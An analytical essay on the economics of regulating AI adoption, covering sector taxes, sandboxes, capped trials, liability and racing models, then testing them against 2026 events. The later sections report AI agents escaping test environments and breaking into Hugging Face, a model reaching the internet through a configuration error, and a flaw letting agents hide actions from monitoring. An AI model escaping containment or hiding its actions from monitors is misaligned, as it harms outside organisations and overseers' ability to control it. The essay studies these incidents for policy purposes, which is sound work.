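Steering research changes which technologies exist, but firms still decide when to use them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each firm receives all the output from the new technology and bears only part of the damage if a disaster strikes. Firms therefore adopt too early, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt first.

### How far firms run ahead of the planner

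Let f be the damage the firm bears each year after a disaster, on the same scale as d. If d = 3 and f = 1.7, a sector does damage worth three times its output, and the firm bears damage worth 1.7 times that output. The planner lets a sector adopt once its d is below the threshold d*. The firm makes the same calculation with f in place of d, so it adopts once f is below d*.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the gap by setting f to the square root of d. A sector with d = 1 then bears all its own damage and a sector with d = 5 bears 45% of it. With their other parameters unchanged, the shares of sectors using the technology are:

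| | Planner, growth of 2.6% | Firms, growth of 2.6% | Planner, growth of 3.8% | Firms, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Year 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| Year 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| Last sectors adopt | Year 43 | Year 31 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

The two paths start together, because the least harmful sectors bear all their own damage. They separate as more harmful sectors begin to adopt.

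The square root is only an example, and it assumes that sectors that do more damage also bear more, which may not be true of a social media platform that profits from disinformation. The main analysis also assumes that f is at least 1, so any firm that can give up the technology after a disaster does. The social media platform would probably keep using it, and the government would have to restrain the platform both before and after the disaster.

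### A tax for each sector

Without a tax, a firm adopts once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (f − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The planner's rule has d instead of f, so the two right-hand sides differ by

τ = μλη × (d − f)N/(ρ − g_N).

If the government charges τ for each year of use before a disaster, the firm adopts exactly when the planner would want it to.

In a sector with d = 3 and f = 1.73 in year 30, with the slower technology, the new technology produces 1.20 a year if the old one produces 1, a gain of 0.20. The expected loss is 0.29 for society but only 0.15 for the firm, so the firm adopts when the planner would wait. A tax of 0.14, or 12% of the sector's output, cuts the firm's gain to about 0.05, so the firm waits too.

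With the faster technology, the tax on the same sector in the same year is 84% of output. The tax is so much higher because the technology's growth rate is close to the discount rate. A regulator who misjudges growth by one percentage point could therefore set the tax far too high or too low.

The tax changes at a rate of g_N − λ(1 − μ) a year. In both calibrated cases it falls towards zero, because learning outpaces growth. If a disaster took an average of 50 years to arrive instead of 20, the tax on the slower technology would keep rising even as a disaster came to seem less likely.

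Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on taxes before the disaster partly because a later tax may not be credible. By then, the firms that can leave the technology have already left and the others cannot, so the tax would not change any firm's choice.

### One tax for everyone, or a sandbox

A government may not be able to set a separate tax for every sector. Suppose accounting has d = 2 and f = 1.8, while social media has d = 5 and f = 1.2. With the slower technology, the adoption dates are:

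| | Accounting | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's date | Year 29 | Year 43 |
| Firms' date, no regulation | Year 27 | Year 21 |

A uniform tax delays adoption in both sectors, but the sector with the lower f always adopts first. A tax high enough to delay adoption in social media until year 43 delays it even longer in accounting, to at least 14 years past that sector's best date. If the tax is set so that accounting adopts on time, social media will already have adopted.

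A uniform tax can reach the optimum only when private and social damage rank the sectors in the same order. The government then needs to correct only the incentives of the sector that should adopt next. In the square-root example, this requires a tax of 6.5% of output in year 30. That is less than the 12% calculated for the sector with d = 3, but it is enough to keep that sector from adopting.

A sandbox, as Acemoglu and Lensman use the word, can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology by letting those below a damage limit choose freely and barring the rest until a set date. Barring social media until year 43 fixes the worse of the two errors, and a small temporary tax can delay accounting by the remaining two years. They prove that some sandbox always improves on no regulation if every firm bears less than the full damage, because a government can bar the most harmful sectors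 for a period in which the planner would not have used the technology there anyway.

The European Union's AI Act also sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. It uses the term "sandbox" differently, for controlled settings in which companies develop and test AI systems.

### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

The analysis so far assumes that firms and the planner agree on μ. In the 2026 model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's belief.

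The running example, with b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, shows the difficulty. Suppose all the harm falls on other people, and the regulator puts the probability of harm at 0.5 while the developer puts it at 0.1. A trial on a share m of users reveals the truth with probability √m and otherwise reveals nothing. The planner expects a net benefit of 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 from each unit of use in the trial. Learning the truth is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45, because the technology may turn out to be harmless and go on sale. The best trial maximises 0.45√m − m, which gives m of about 5%.

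| Rule | First-period users, as a share of the population |
|---|---|
| Planner's choice | 5% |
| No regulation | 100% |
| Developer pays for all harm that occurs | 100% |
| Tax equal to the harm the regulator expects | 16% |
| Trial capped at 5%, then a decision on approval | 5% |

A developer who must pay for realised harm, but sees only a 10% chance of a harm of 4, expects to pay 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 on a benefit of 1 and so releases to everyone. A tax of 2, the harm the regulator expects, prevents this. But the developer still tests on too many people, because it is 90% sure the trial will go well and so values the result at 0.81 instead of 0.45.

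If the regulator knew the developer's belief, it could bring the trial down to 5% with a tax of 2.8. But the same tax would make a developer with a belief of 0.4 test on only 2%. Asking developers what they believe does not solve the problem, because they pay less tax if they claim to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows full release if expected benefits exceed expected harm, and otherwise permits a trial up to a cap. After the trial, it approves wider release or orders withdrawal. Developers at least as optimistic as the regulator all want a larger trial than the cap allows, so they choose the cap, and the regulator needn't know their beliefs. A constant tax per user would not achieve the same result, but a tax could if it confiscated all revenue from a developer who departed from the permitted number of users.

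They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real trial of this kind. But a voluntary trial does not remove the need for a cap, because developers in the model who choose to test still test on too many people.

The rule achieves what is optimal under the regulator's beliefs, even if the estimate of 0.5 is bad. The 2026 model also takes the AI system as given. In a 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues let developers choose how innovative to make the system, and found that testing and approval no longer guarantee an efficient result because developers may build the wrong system.

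Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release in less depth. They represent it by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator either permits or forbids release and has no reason to run a trial. In Gans's model, by contrast, a partial rollout can be worthwhile even when adopters cannot quit.

People may also fail to notice harm to themselves, such as manipulation. Users who expect such harm will pay less, which gives the developer a reason to hold back. When users overlook it, the price stays high and the gap between private and social choices widens. The two-stage rule still works if the regulator counts the harm that users miss.

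### When the regulator cannot tell what the developer will learn

The two-stage rule relies on a trial whose results everyone can see. But developers may also learn privately, and a regulator may not know in advance whether they will learn anything, what they will learn, or how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that does best under the least favourable pattern of learning.

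The proposed policy combines a fixed fee for undertaking risky research with a quota on how far development may go, and no tax on each advance. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information. So if the developer privately learns bad news and decides to stop early, the regulator would want to stop too. The fee is preferable to a tax on each advance because the tax would interfere with that decision, while a fee already paid does not.

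The quota limits how far a developer can go after becoming only slightly more optimistic. Suppose each advance brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4, half of which the developer bears. The developer continues while μ, the probability that the technology is harmful, is below 0.5, but the regulator would continue only below 0.25. If no disaster occurs and μ drifts from 0.45 to 0.3, the developer continues throughout, although the regulator would have stopped at every point. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under rules without a hard quota, such as a constant tax on each advance, the regulator's losses from this kind of learning can have no limit.

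A fixed quota can also block a technology that has become safe. If the regulator is learning too, the best rule adjusts the quota, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator with little expertise will therefore adjust it slowly, delaying good technologies. Planning for the worst case leads to excessive caution here, much like the maximin rule.

### Why liability may not deter

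Making firms pay for realised harm has a clear attraction, since the regulator does not have to forecast anything. It works in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues when developers share society's beliefs and can pay in full. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. In the running example, the highest probability of harm at which a release goes ahead depends on the most the firm could pay:

| | Damage of 4 | Damage of 400 |
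|---|---|---|
| Planner | 25% | 0.25% |
| Firm that can pay 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Firm that can pay 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Firm that can pay 1 | Any probability short of certainty | Any probability short of certainty |

If paying for the damage would already bankrupt a firm, liability gives it no extra reason to avoid damage a hundred times worse. After human extinction, there would be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. Even with smaller harms, a court may struggle to measure the damage or trace it to one AI system.

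Charging for expected harm in advance works better. If the charge would take all the revenue from a full release, the developer gains nothing by releasing, and the planner would also refuse in those cases. Trials remain a problem because the developer may be unable to pay the full charge. At μ = 0.5, the charge should be 2 per unit of use, but a developer with no other money can pay only its revenue of 1. Testing more people then costs it nothing, so it tests everyone instead of 5%.

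*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. This can work only if the firm bears the cost before a catastrophe, for example through a bond or an insurance premium.

Compulsory insurance turns uncertain future damages into a premium paid now. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, and insurers cannot pool a worldwide harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks and that outside pressure matters most there. It argues that competition already leads them to spend on preventing many ordinary accidents, because that kind of safety is hard to separate from product quality. Its evidence of neglect includes reports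 of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, which are suggestive but do not measure how far spending falls short.

### Racing when winning is a loss

A firm that would delay adopting a technology if it had no rivals may hurry if a rival could adopt it first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

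Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to favour speed more and raises the risk that AGI, once built, ends in doom. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 10 if all goes well, and every firm loses 20 if doom occurs, whoever caused it. If p is the probability of doom, winning is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, which is negative once p exceeds one-third. If enough firms enter to push p to 60%, winning is worth −8. With two firms left, each equally likely to win, racing is worth ½ × 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −10. A firm that drops out still faces the 60% risk from its rival, so it gets −12. Both therefore race, although both would get zero if neither did.

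Raising the loss from 20 to 200 does not stop the firms from racing, because the loss occurs whoever wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that a worse shared catastrophe widens the conditions under which firms race at an expected loss. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a two-firm model in which high risk rules out perpetual racing. Such results can differ partly because one firm's restraint may make the world safer in some models but not in others. If dropping out cuts the probability of doom from 60% to 55%, a firm still races when the loss is 20 (an expected payoff of −10, against −11 for dropping out), but drops out when it is 200 (−118 against −110).

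Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine four policies and find that each can improve welfare in some environments:

- **Fewer firms.** Consolidation moves resources from speed to safety.
- **Limits on resources such as computing power.** More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, so a limit could then backfire.
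- **Commitment.** If one firm can convincingly promise to go slower and spend more on safety, its rivals slow down too.
- **A cautious public project.** A government developer that puts safety first can make private firms more careful. If it hurried, it would be one more competitor.

The case for consolidation depends on how firms create the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose unsafe activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the group less reckless. A merger that left two firms would therefore reduce risk in the 2026 model but could raise it in Polborn's.

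Competition can also make firms deploy a technology too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy prematurely to gain the advantage of being first, especially when their technologies are closely related, but may instead wait to learn from rivals' experiments. A regulator therefore has to establish which problem an industry has before trying to slow it down.

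### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | What the regulator needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tax for each sector | Social and private damage, the chance of being stuck, the hazard and the growth rate | Small errors about growth can change the tax several times over |
| Uniform tax | The gap between social and private damage in the next sector that should adopt | It cannot change the order of adoption |
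| Sandbox by sector | Which sectors could do the most harm, and when the risk is low enough to admit them | Sectors inside it still adopt too early |
| Liability for realised harm | How much harm occurred and who caused it | Optimistic firms discount it, and firms that would be bankrupt or gone ignore it |
| Tax on expected harm | The expected harm and the developer's beliefs | Developers misreport their beliefs and run trials that are too large |
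| Capped trial, then approval or withdrawal | Benefits, expected harm and how much a trial reveals | The regulator's own beliefs may be wrong, or developers may build the wrong system |
| Fixed fee and hard quota | Both sides' payoffs and the regulator's own belief, but not what the developer learns | It holds back good technologies if the regulator learns slowly |
| Compulsory insurance | Whether insurers can price the risk and pay claims | Insurers exclude or misprice catastrophes |
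| Consolidation | How the number of firms affects the danger | Two remaining rivals may be more reckless than many |
| Limit on computing power | Whether the industry is above the critical number of firms | Below that number, it may reduce safety |
| Safety commitment by a firm | Whether the firm is keeping its promise | Rivals who cannot check have no reason to slow down |
| Public project | Whether private firms would respond by slowing down | It adds to the race if it puts speed first |

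## Checking whether the model fits AI development

The taxes, caps and waiting times worked out so far depend on assumptions that economists mostly chose in 2023 and 2024. Since then, AI companies have had accidents during tests and have paused their own training, which gives some evidence about whether those assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the modeller needs to know whether it makes the advice too cautious or too bold, and whether the model can be fixed.

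### Speed of adoption and of progress

If time in Acemoglu and Lensman's model started with the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the first sectors would adopt AI in about 2032 or 2041 and the last in about 2066 or 2082, depending on how fast AI improves. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which Gans describes as the fastest growth of any technology up to then.

Trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than switching a whole sector to AI. The adoption speeds that Levy Yeyati fitted to surveys imply that AI will take between 7 and 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use. The calibrated planner takes 18 years to cover the same range with the slower technology and 31 with the faster one. Most of the difference comes earlier, because the planner waits more than 20 years before a tenth of sectors adopt. This is consistent with the model, which describes what a planner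 should do and predicts that firms will move too soon. But a planner today can no longer choose the model's first two decades, when almost nobody uses the technology.

Capability is harder to fit into the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that OpenAI judged GPT-4, at its release in 2023, to be probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's systems during a test.

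Acemoglu and Lensman use one quantity, N, for both a technology's output and its potential damage. That is reasonable if the two grow together. But an AI model's ability to do damage could grow as fast as its ability to complete long tasks, while economic output grows by a few percent a year. If potential damage grew 5% a year faster than output, a sector that starts with damage of twice its output would reach 3.3 times after ten years and 5.4 times after twenty. Their model would then support adoption too readily in later years. Giving damage its own growth rate would fix this, though nobody has measured that rate.

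### Growth above the discount rate

The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate forever, which rules out the fastest forecasts for AI. Adoption falls towards zero as growth nears that rate, so a reader might conclude that growth of 10% would call for extreme caution.

That conclusion depends on the word "forever". Suppose the new technology grows at 10% a year for 20 years and at 2% afterwards, with all the other values unchanged. At a 4% discount rate, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows along the same path has a present value of

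(e^(0.06 × 20) − 1)/0.06 + e^(0.06 × 20)/0.02 ≈ 205.

This is less than half of the 500 for a loss that grows at 3.8% forever. Meanwhile the benefit of using the technology rises very quickly, because it is more than twice as productive as the old one after ten years. The planner's path is then:

| Year | Share of sectors, 10% growth for 20 years, then 2% | Share of sectors, 3.8% growth forever |
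|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% |

The last sectors adopt in year 16 instead of year 59, so for a temporary burst of growth, the original assumption makes the advice too cautious by several decades. Correcting it takes one extra line of algebra. This faster adoption still depends on the planner becoming more confident as years pass without a disaster. If the belief stayed at 20%, the planner would never adopt in more than about 75% of sectors.

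### Harm before release

In both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology causes damage only if someone adopts it.

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had not released did serious harm. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, when the AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents gained control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

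Other companies had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists intrusions by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, all of which either happened during tests or were found in reviews of tests. Anthropic and Google each reported that three organisations were affected.

A rule that delayed only the release of these AI models would not have prevented any of this. The adoption models therefore make continued development look too attractive and laboratory tests look safer than they are. In the running example, waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.72 and adopting at once is worth 0.38. If a harmful technology also does one-off damage of 2 during the test, waiting is worth only 0.72 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.32, and the planner would do better to skip the test. Better containment that cuts the damage to 1 raises the value of waiting to 0.52, so testing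 is worthwhile again. The adoption models need a separate damage term for development and testing, and the planner's choices should include spending on containment.

The size of that term is very uncertain. In the July test, OpenAI asked the agents to find and exploit security flaws, so the incident is weak evidence about how often ordinary development causes harm.

### When silence is good news

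Gans assumes that "no news is good news", meaning that a quiet period lowers the belief in harm. This assumption requires that somebody would notice any damage that occurred.

OpenAI detected the July intrusion six days after it ended. Its staff had seen models reach the internet in late May, and the company later conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher traced suspicious activity against Hugging Face back to 13 May. There was no evidence that the May activity had led to a breach, but monitoring had missed it, so the quiet weeks before July were not a reliable sign of safety.

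Rare failures are also easy to miss. Anthropic found the three affected organisations by reviewing 141,000 test runs. If each intrusion took place in a single run, a reviewer who checked 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding an intrusion.

Years without an observed disaster lower the belief less if people can miss disasters. With Acemoglu and Lensman's hazard of 5% a year, 20 such years lower the belief from 20% to 8% if people notice every disaster, but only to about 15% if they notice half. Nearly half of that 15% is the probability that a disaster has already begun. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the probability that somebody would have noticed it by now corrects for this, as with the detection rate s for tests.

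**A rising hazard.** Even perfect monitoring may reveal little if the danger grows with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's hazard rate is constant, so a year without a disaster is equally informative whether the technology is new or mature. To allow for a changing hazard, let H be the sum of the yearly hazard rates so far. The belief after a quiet period is then

μe^(−H) / [μe^(−H) + 1 − μ].

Suppose that, if AI is harmful, the hazard is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year. After five years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 3.1%. A harmful technology would have had a 97% chance of causing no damage in that time, so the absence of damage is almost no evidence of safety. The probability that AI is harmful falls only from 20% to 19.5%, while the hazard rises to 3.2% in the sixth year, so the expected risk for the coming year has risen about 31-fold, from 0.02%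 to 0.61%.

| Quiet years so far | Belief, constant 5% hazard | Risk in the next year | Belief, doubling hazard | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.98% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 17.7% | 0.86% | 19.9% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.79% | 19.5% | 0.61% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 0.70% | 16.2% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 0.64% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 12.1% | 0.59% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If the hazard is constant, the risk is highest at the start and falls with every year that passes without a disaster. Years without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety if the hazard keeps doubling, and they become strong evidence only after the hazard has grown so large that a harmful technology would probably have caused a disaster already. A planner who wrongly assumed a constant hazard would be too cautious in the first few years and then expand adoption as the danger grew.

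Häggström makes a related argument about the tests AI companies run before release. No released model has caused a society-wide disaster, but he attributes this mostly to models not yet being capable enough to seriously challenge the tests. He also notes that people keep finding new abilities in a model for months after its release, so a quiet period may have to restart with each new model.

The doubling is an illustration, not an estimate. If defences improve as fast as capability, the hazard might stay flat or fall. A modeller could look for the trend by counting serious incidents per model generation and adjusting for the amount of testing, since companies that test more will find more incidents. If the counts are inconclusive, the modeller should report the recommendation under both a flat and a rising hazard.

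### Hosted models and published weights

Whether adopters can reverse their decision depends partly on how a developer releases a model. Customers use a hosted model over the internet, and it runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can restrict or withdraw it within hours. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, which are the settings it learned in training, anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall those copies.

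A model with a single irreversibility η for "AI" can give the wrong answer for both kinds of release. In the running example, waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if s × η exceeds 0.37. Suppose that tests catch 60% of harmful models, and that η is 0.1 for hosted models and 0.9 for published weights:

| | η | s × η | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.30 | Release now |
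| Hosted model | 0.1 | 0.06 | Release now |
| Published weights | 0.9 | 0.54 | Wait |

Basing the decision on the average is too bold for publishing weights. In other cases it could be too cautious for hosting, for example if better tests pushed the average above 0.37. The modeller can correct for this within the models by treating hosting and publication as two separate decisions, with hosting first.

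A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but the release may still be hard to reverse. Schools or companies that have reorganised their work around the model may find it hard to give up, and thieves might copy the weights. If η is otherwise 0.1, a 30% chance of theft before anyone discovers the harm raises it to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, about the level at which a perfect test would justify waiting. Spending on security helps keep a release reversible, a benefit that the adoption models omit.

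### Whether AI speeds up learning about its own risks

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns at the same rate whatever the state of the technology. If capable AI systems can help find the dangers of AI, learning should speed up as the systems improve, and a planner who holds back development would also slow learning.

OpenAI produced some evidence of this after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September 2026. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. The company then fixed the weaknesses. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use,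 so outsiders benefited too.

This is good evidence for a narrow kind of safety research. Engineers can check for themselves whether an agent escaped from a test environment. Research into what a model would do once people rely on it is much harder to check, especially if the model doing the research has the same faults as the one under study. Häggström points out that a test is circular if its result can be trusted only when the model isn't trying to deceive the testers. More research would not solve that problem by itself.

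If AI speeds up safety research, a planner can learn more between building a capable system and releasing it than the original model implies. That supports building a system and holding it back for study, but only if the developer can contain it in the meantime. A corrected model would let the detection rate s rise with capability and would include the damage that testing might do. But s could fall instead if AI systems also become better at hiding their faults.

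### Odds that nobody can measure

Acemoglu and Lensman based their 20% chance of disaster loosely on a survey of AI experts, but they assumed the range of possible damage.

Häggström argues that nobody has reliable probabilities of catastrophe for new AI models. He judges the current risk to be well above 10% and would require developers to show that it is small before they release anything. Since the calibration relies on a survey of opinions, it could be too high or too low, and the error has large effects. With the slower technology, full adoption comes in year 14 if the starting belief is 2% and in year 64 if it is 50%. More precise arithmetic cannot fix this, but a modeller can calculate the belief at which the decision changes and ask whether the evidence puts the true figure clearly above or below it.

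A deeper objection is that the probability isn't fixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

In the running example, full adoption loses 0.2 a period at μ = 0.3, so a planner who treats μ as fixed refuses the technology. If precautions lowered μ to 0.2 but reduced the benefits by 0.1 a period, adopting with them would gain 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1 a period. Treating μ as fixed therefore makes the advice too cautious in this case. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become optimal if rules or other measures prevent misuse.

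But if the same precautions lower μ only to 0.25, adoption with precautions loses 0.1. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but doubts that careful practice and moderate caution are enough to make it acceptable. The disagreement is about how much a given amount of care lowers μ. A planner should not assume a lower μ for a developer until someone outside the company has checked the work.

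### Many decision-makers, each taking a small risk

The model's planner chooses once for everyone. In practice, several companies each decide about one AI model at a time, and competition pushes them to hurry. Even without competition, their separate decisions can add up to a risk that nobody would have chosen.

Häggström illustrates this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson sets his own at 2%. If every developer applied that limit to each release separately, and each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 releases would require the risk from each one to be less than 0.06%.

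A model with one planner and one adoption decision allows too much total risk if people apply its limit to each release separately. The fix is to set a total amount of acceptable risk and subtract each release's risk from it, although somebody would then need the authority to divide the total between companies and countries. If the releases all share the same flaw, their risks overlap, and the total risk will be smaller than if they were independent.

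The planner also counts everybody's benefits and harms, but the people who would bear the risk have had almost no say in AI development. Häggström thinks that requiring individual consent, as doctors do, would be unworkable because any one person could veto a project that affects many. He argues for a democratic decision by well-informed voters, which no model in this literature includes.

### An alternative that is not safe

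In the models, the alternative to AI is an old technology that carries no danger. Aaronson defends his 2% partly by arguing that other things may destroy humanity if nobody builds advanced AI, and that AI might save us from them. Amodei adds the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first if others stop.

If staying with the old technology is dangerous, a model that treats it as safe will be too reluctant to ever adopt AI. It is less clear that the model will recommend waiting too long. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and AI would halve that chance. Over a century, AI would lower the chance of extinction from these dangers from 9.5% to 4.9%, so a planner who cared only about survival would accept a one-time 2% risk of extinction from adopting AI. Delaying adoption by ten years would give up only about half a percentage point of that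 reduction. If ten years of work could cut the one-time risk from 2% to 1%, the planner should wait.

The argument about rivals depends on who waits. If everyone delays together, the half-point estimate holds. If one country delays while a less careful rival goes ahead, the alternative to the country's own AI is the rival's AI, and the modeller has to estimate how much more dangerous that would be. Each case needs a separate calculation, because no single "safer technology" can represent the alternative in every case.

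### The 2026 pauses as experiments in waiting

Three pauses in 2026 show what waiting looks like. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the escape from its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that training aimed at deployment was paused for two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

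A second pause began on 20 September, after the research model reached the internet, and lasted 11 days. OpenAI used it for the escape tests with teams of agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

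On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

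| | Length | Prompted by | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | The July break-in | Resources moved to safety |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | A research model reaching the internet | Unknown flaws found and repaired, existing monitors tested |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | No incident | None yet on the delay itself |

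These pauses are very short by the standards of the adoption models. At a hazard of 5% a year, six weeks without damage lower a belief of 20% to 19.9%. If learning came only from the passage of time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, none of the pauses would have been worthwhile. Their value must come from the work people did during them, which was mostly repair. OpenAI did learn that its environments had unknown weaknesses, but it used the information mainly to fix them and start again, so the September pause is more like spending to lower μ than waiting to learn about the risk.

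The August pause shows the risk of judging such work too early. Another model got past OpenAI's restrictions about three weeks after the largest training run restarted. Two weeks were not enough to close every route out, but the pause may still have helped, since the September incident was much smaller than the July one. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns its researchers had raised.

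Waiting is useful only if some result would end it. OpenAI resumed training in October after fixing the flaws its agents had found. That condition is fairly concrete, though OpenAI itself judged whether it had been met. Anthropic's condition is that it must be satisfied with its progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were or how many remain.

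Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. METR's doubling time is about three months, so the legal wait would last roughly one doubling and the trial wait about a sixth of one. The proposal would delay a new model's use in developing the next generation, where a rising hazard would do the most harm, rather than its release to customers.

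Amodei called the delays costly, though Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement. One morning's share price is poor evidence of what a pause costs, and investors may have expected a longer pause. It is also hard to generalise from companies that chose to wait. According to Diario TI, Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has echoed the call for rules.

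### What simple models are for

Defenders of the models can argue that they are still useful despite these failures, because nobody should have read them as timetables. Acemoglu and Lensman describe their paper as a first attempt, warn that its conclusions depend on its assumptions, and call for better measurement of parameters about which there is "a huge amount of uncertainty". They also name several things they left out, including the possibility that early adoption raises the risk or helps people learn.

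Gans's reply to them shows what simple models can do. It traces much of the disagreement about a pause to how harm comes to light, which people can investigate for a particular harm. Similarly, the rising-hazard example shows that anyone reassured by five quiet years needs to know how the hazard is changing over time. It does not establish that AI is becoming more dangerous.

This defence has limits, because a model can expose only the assumptions that somebody has written into it, and all the early adoption models left out harm from systems still in the laboratory. Readers also tend to remember a figure such as "40 years" but forget the conditions attached to it. Modellers can reduce that danger by publishing each date alongside the change in assumptions that would move it most. For Acemoglu and Lensman's faster technology, replacing permanent growth of 3.8% with a 20-year burst of 10% moves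 full adoption from year 59 to year 16.
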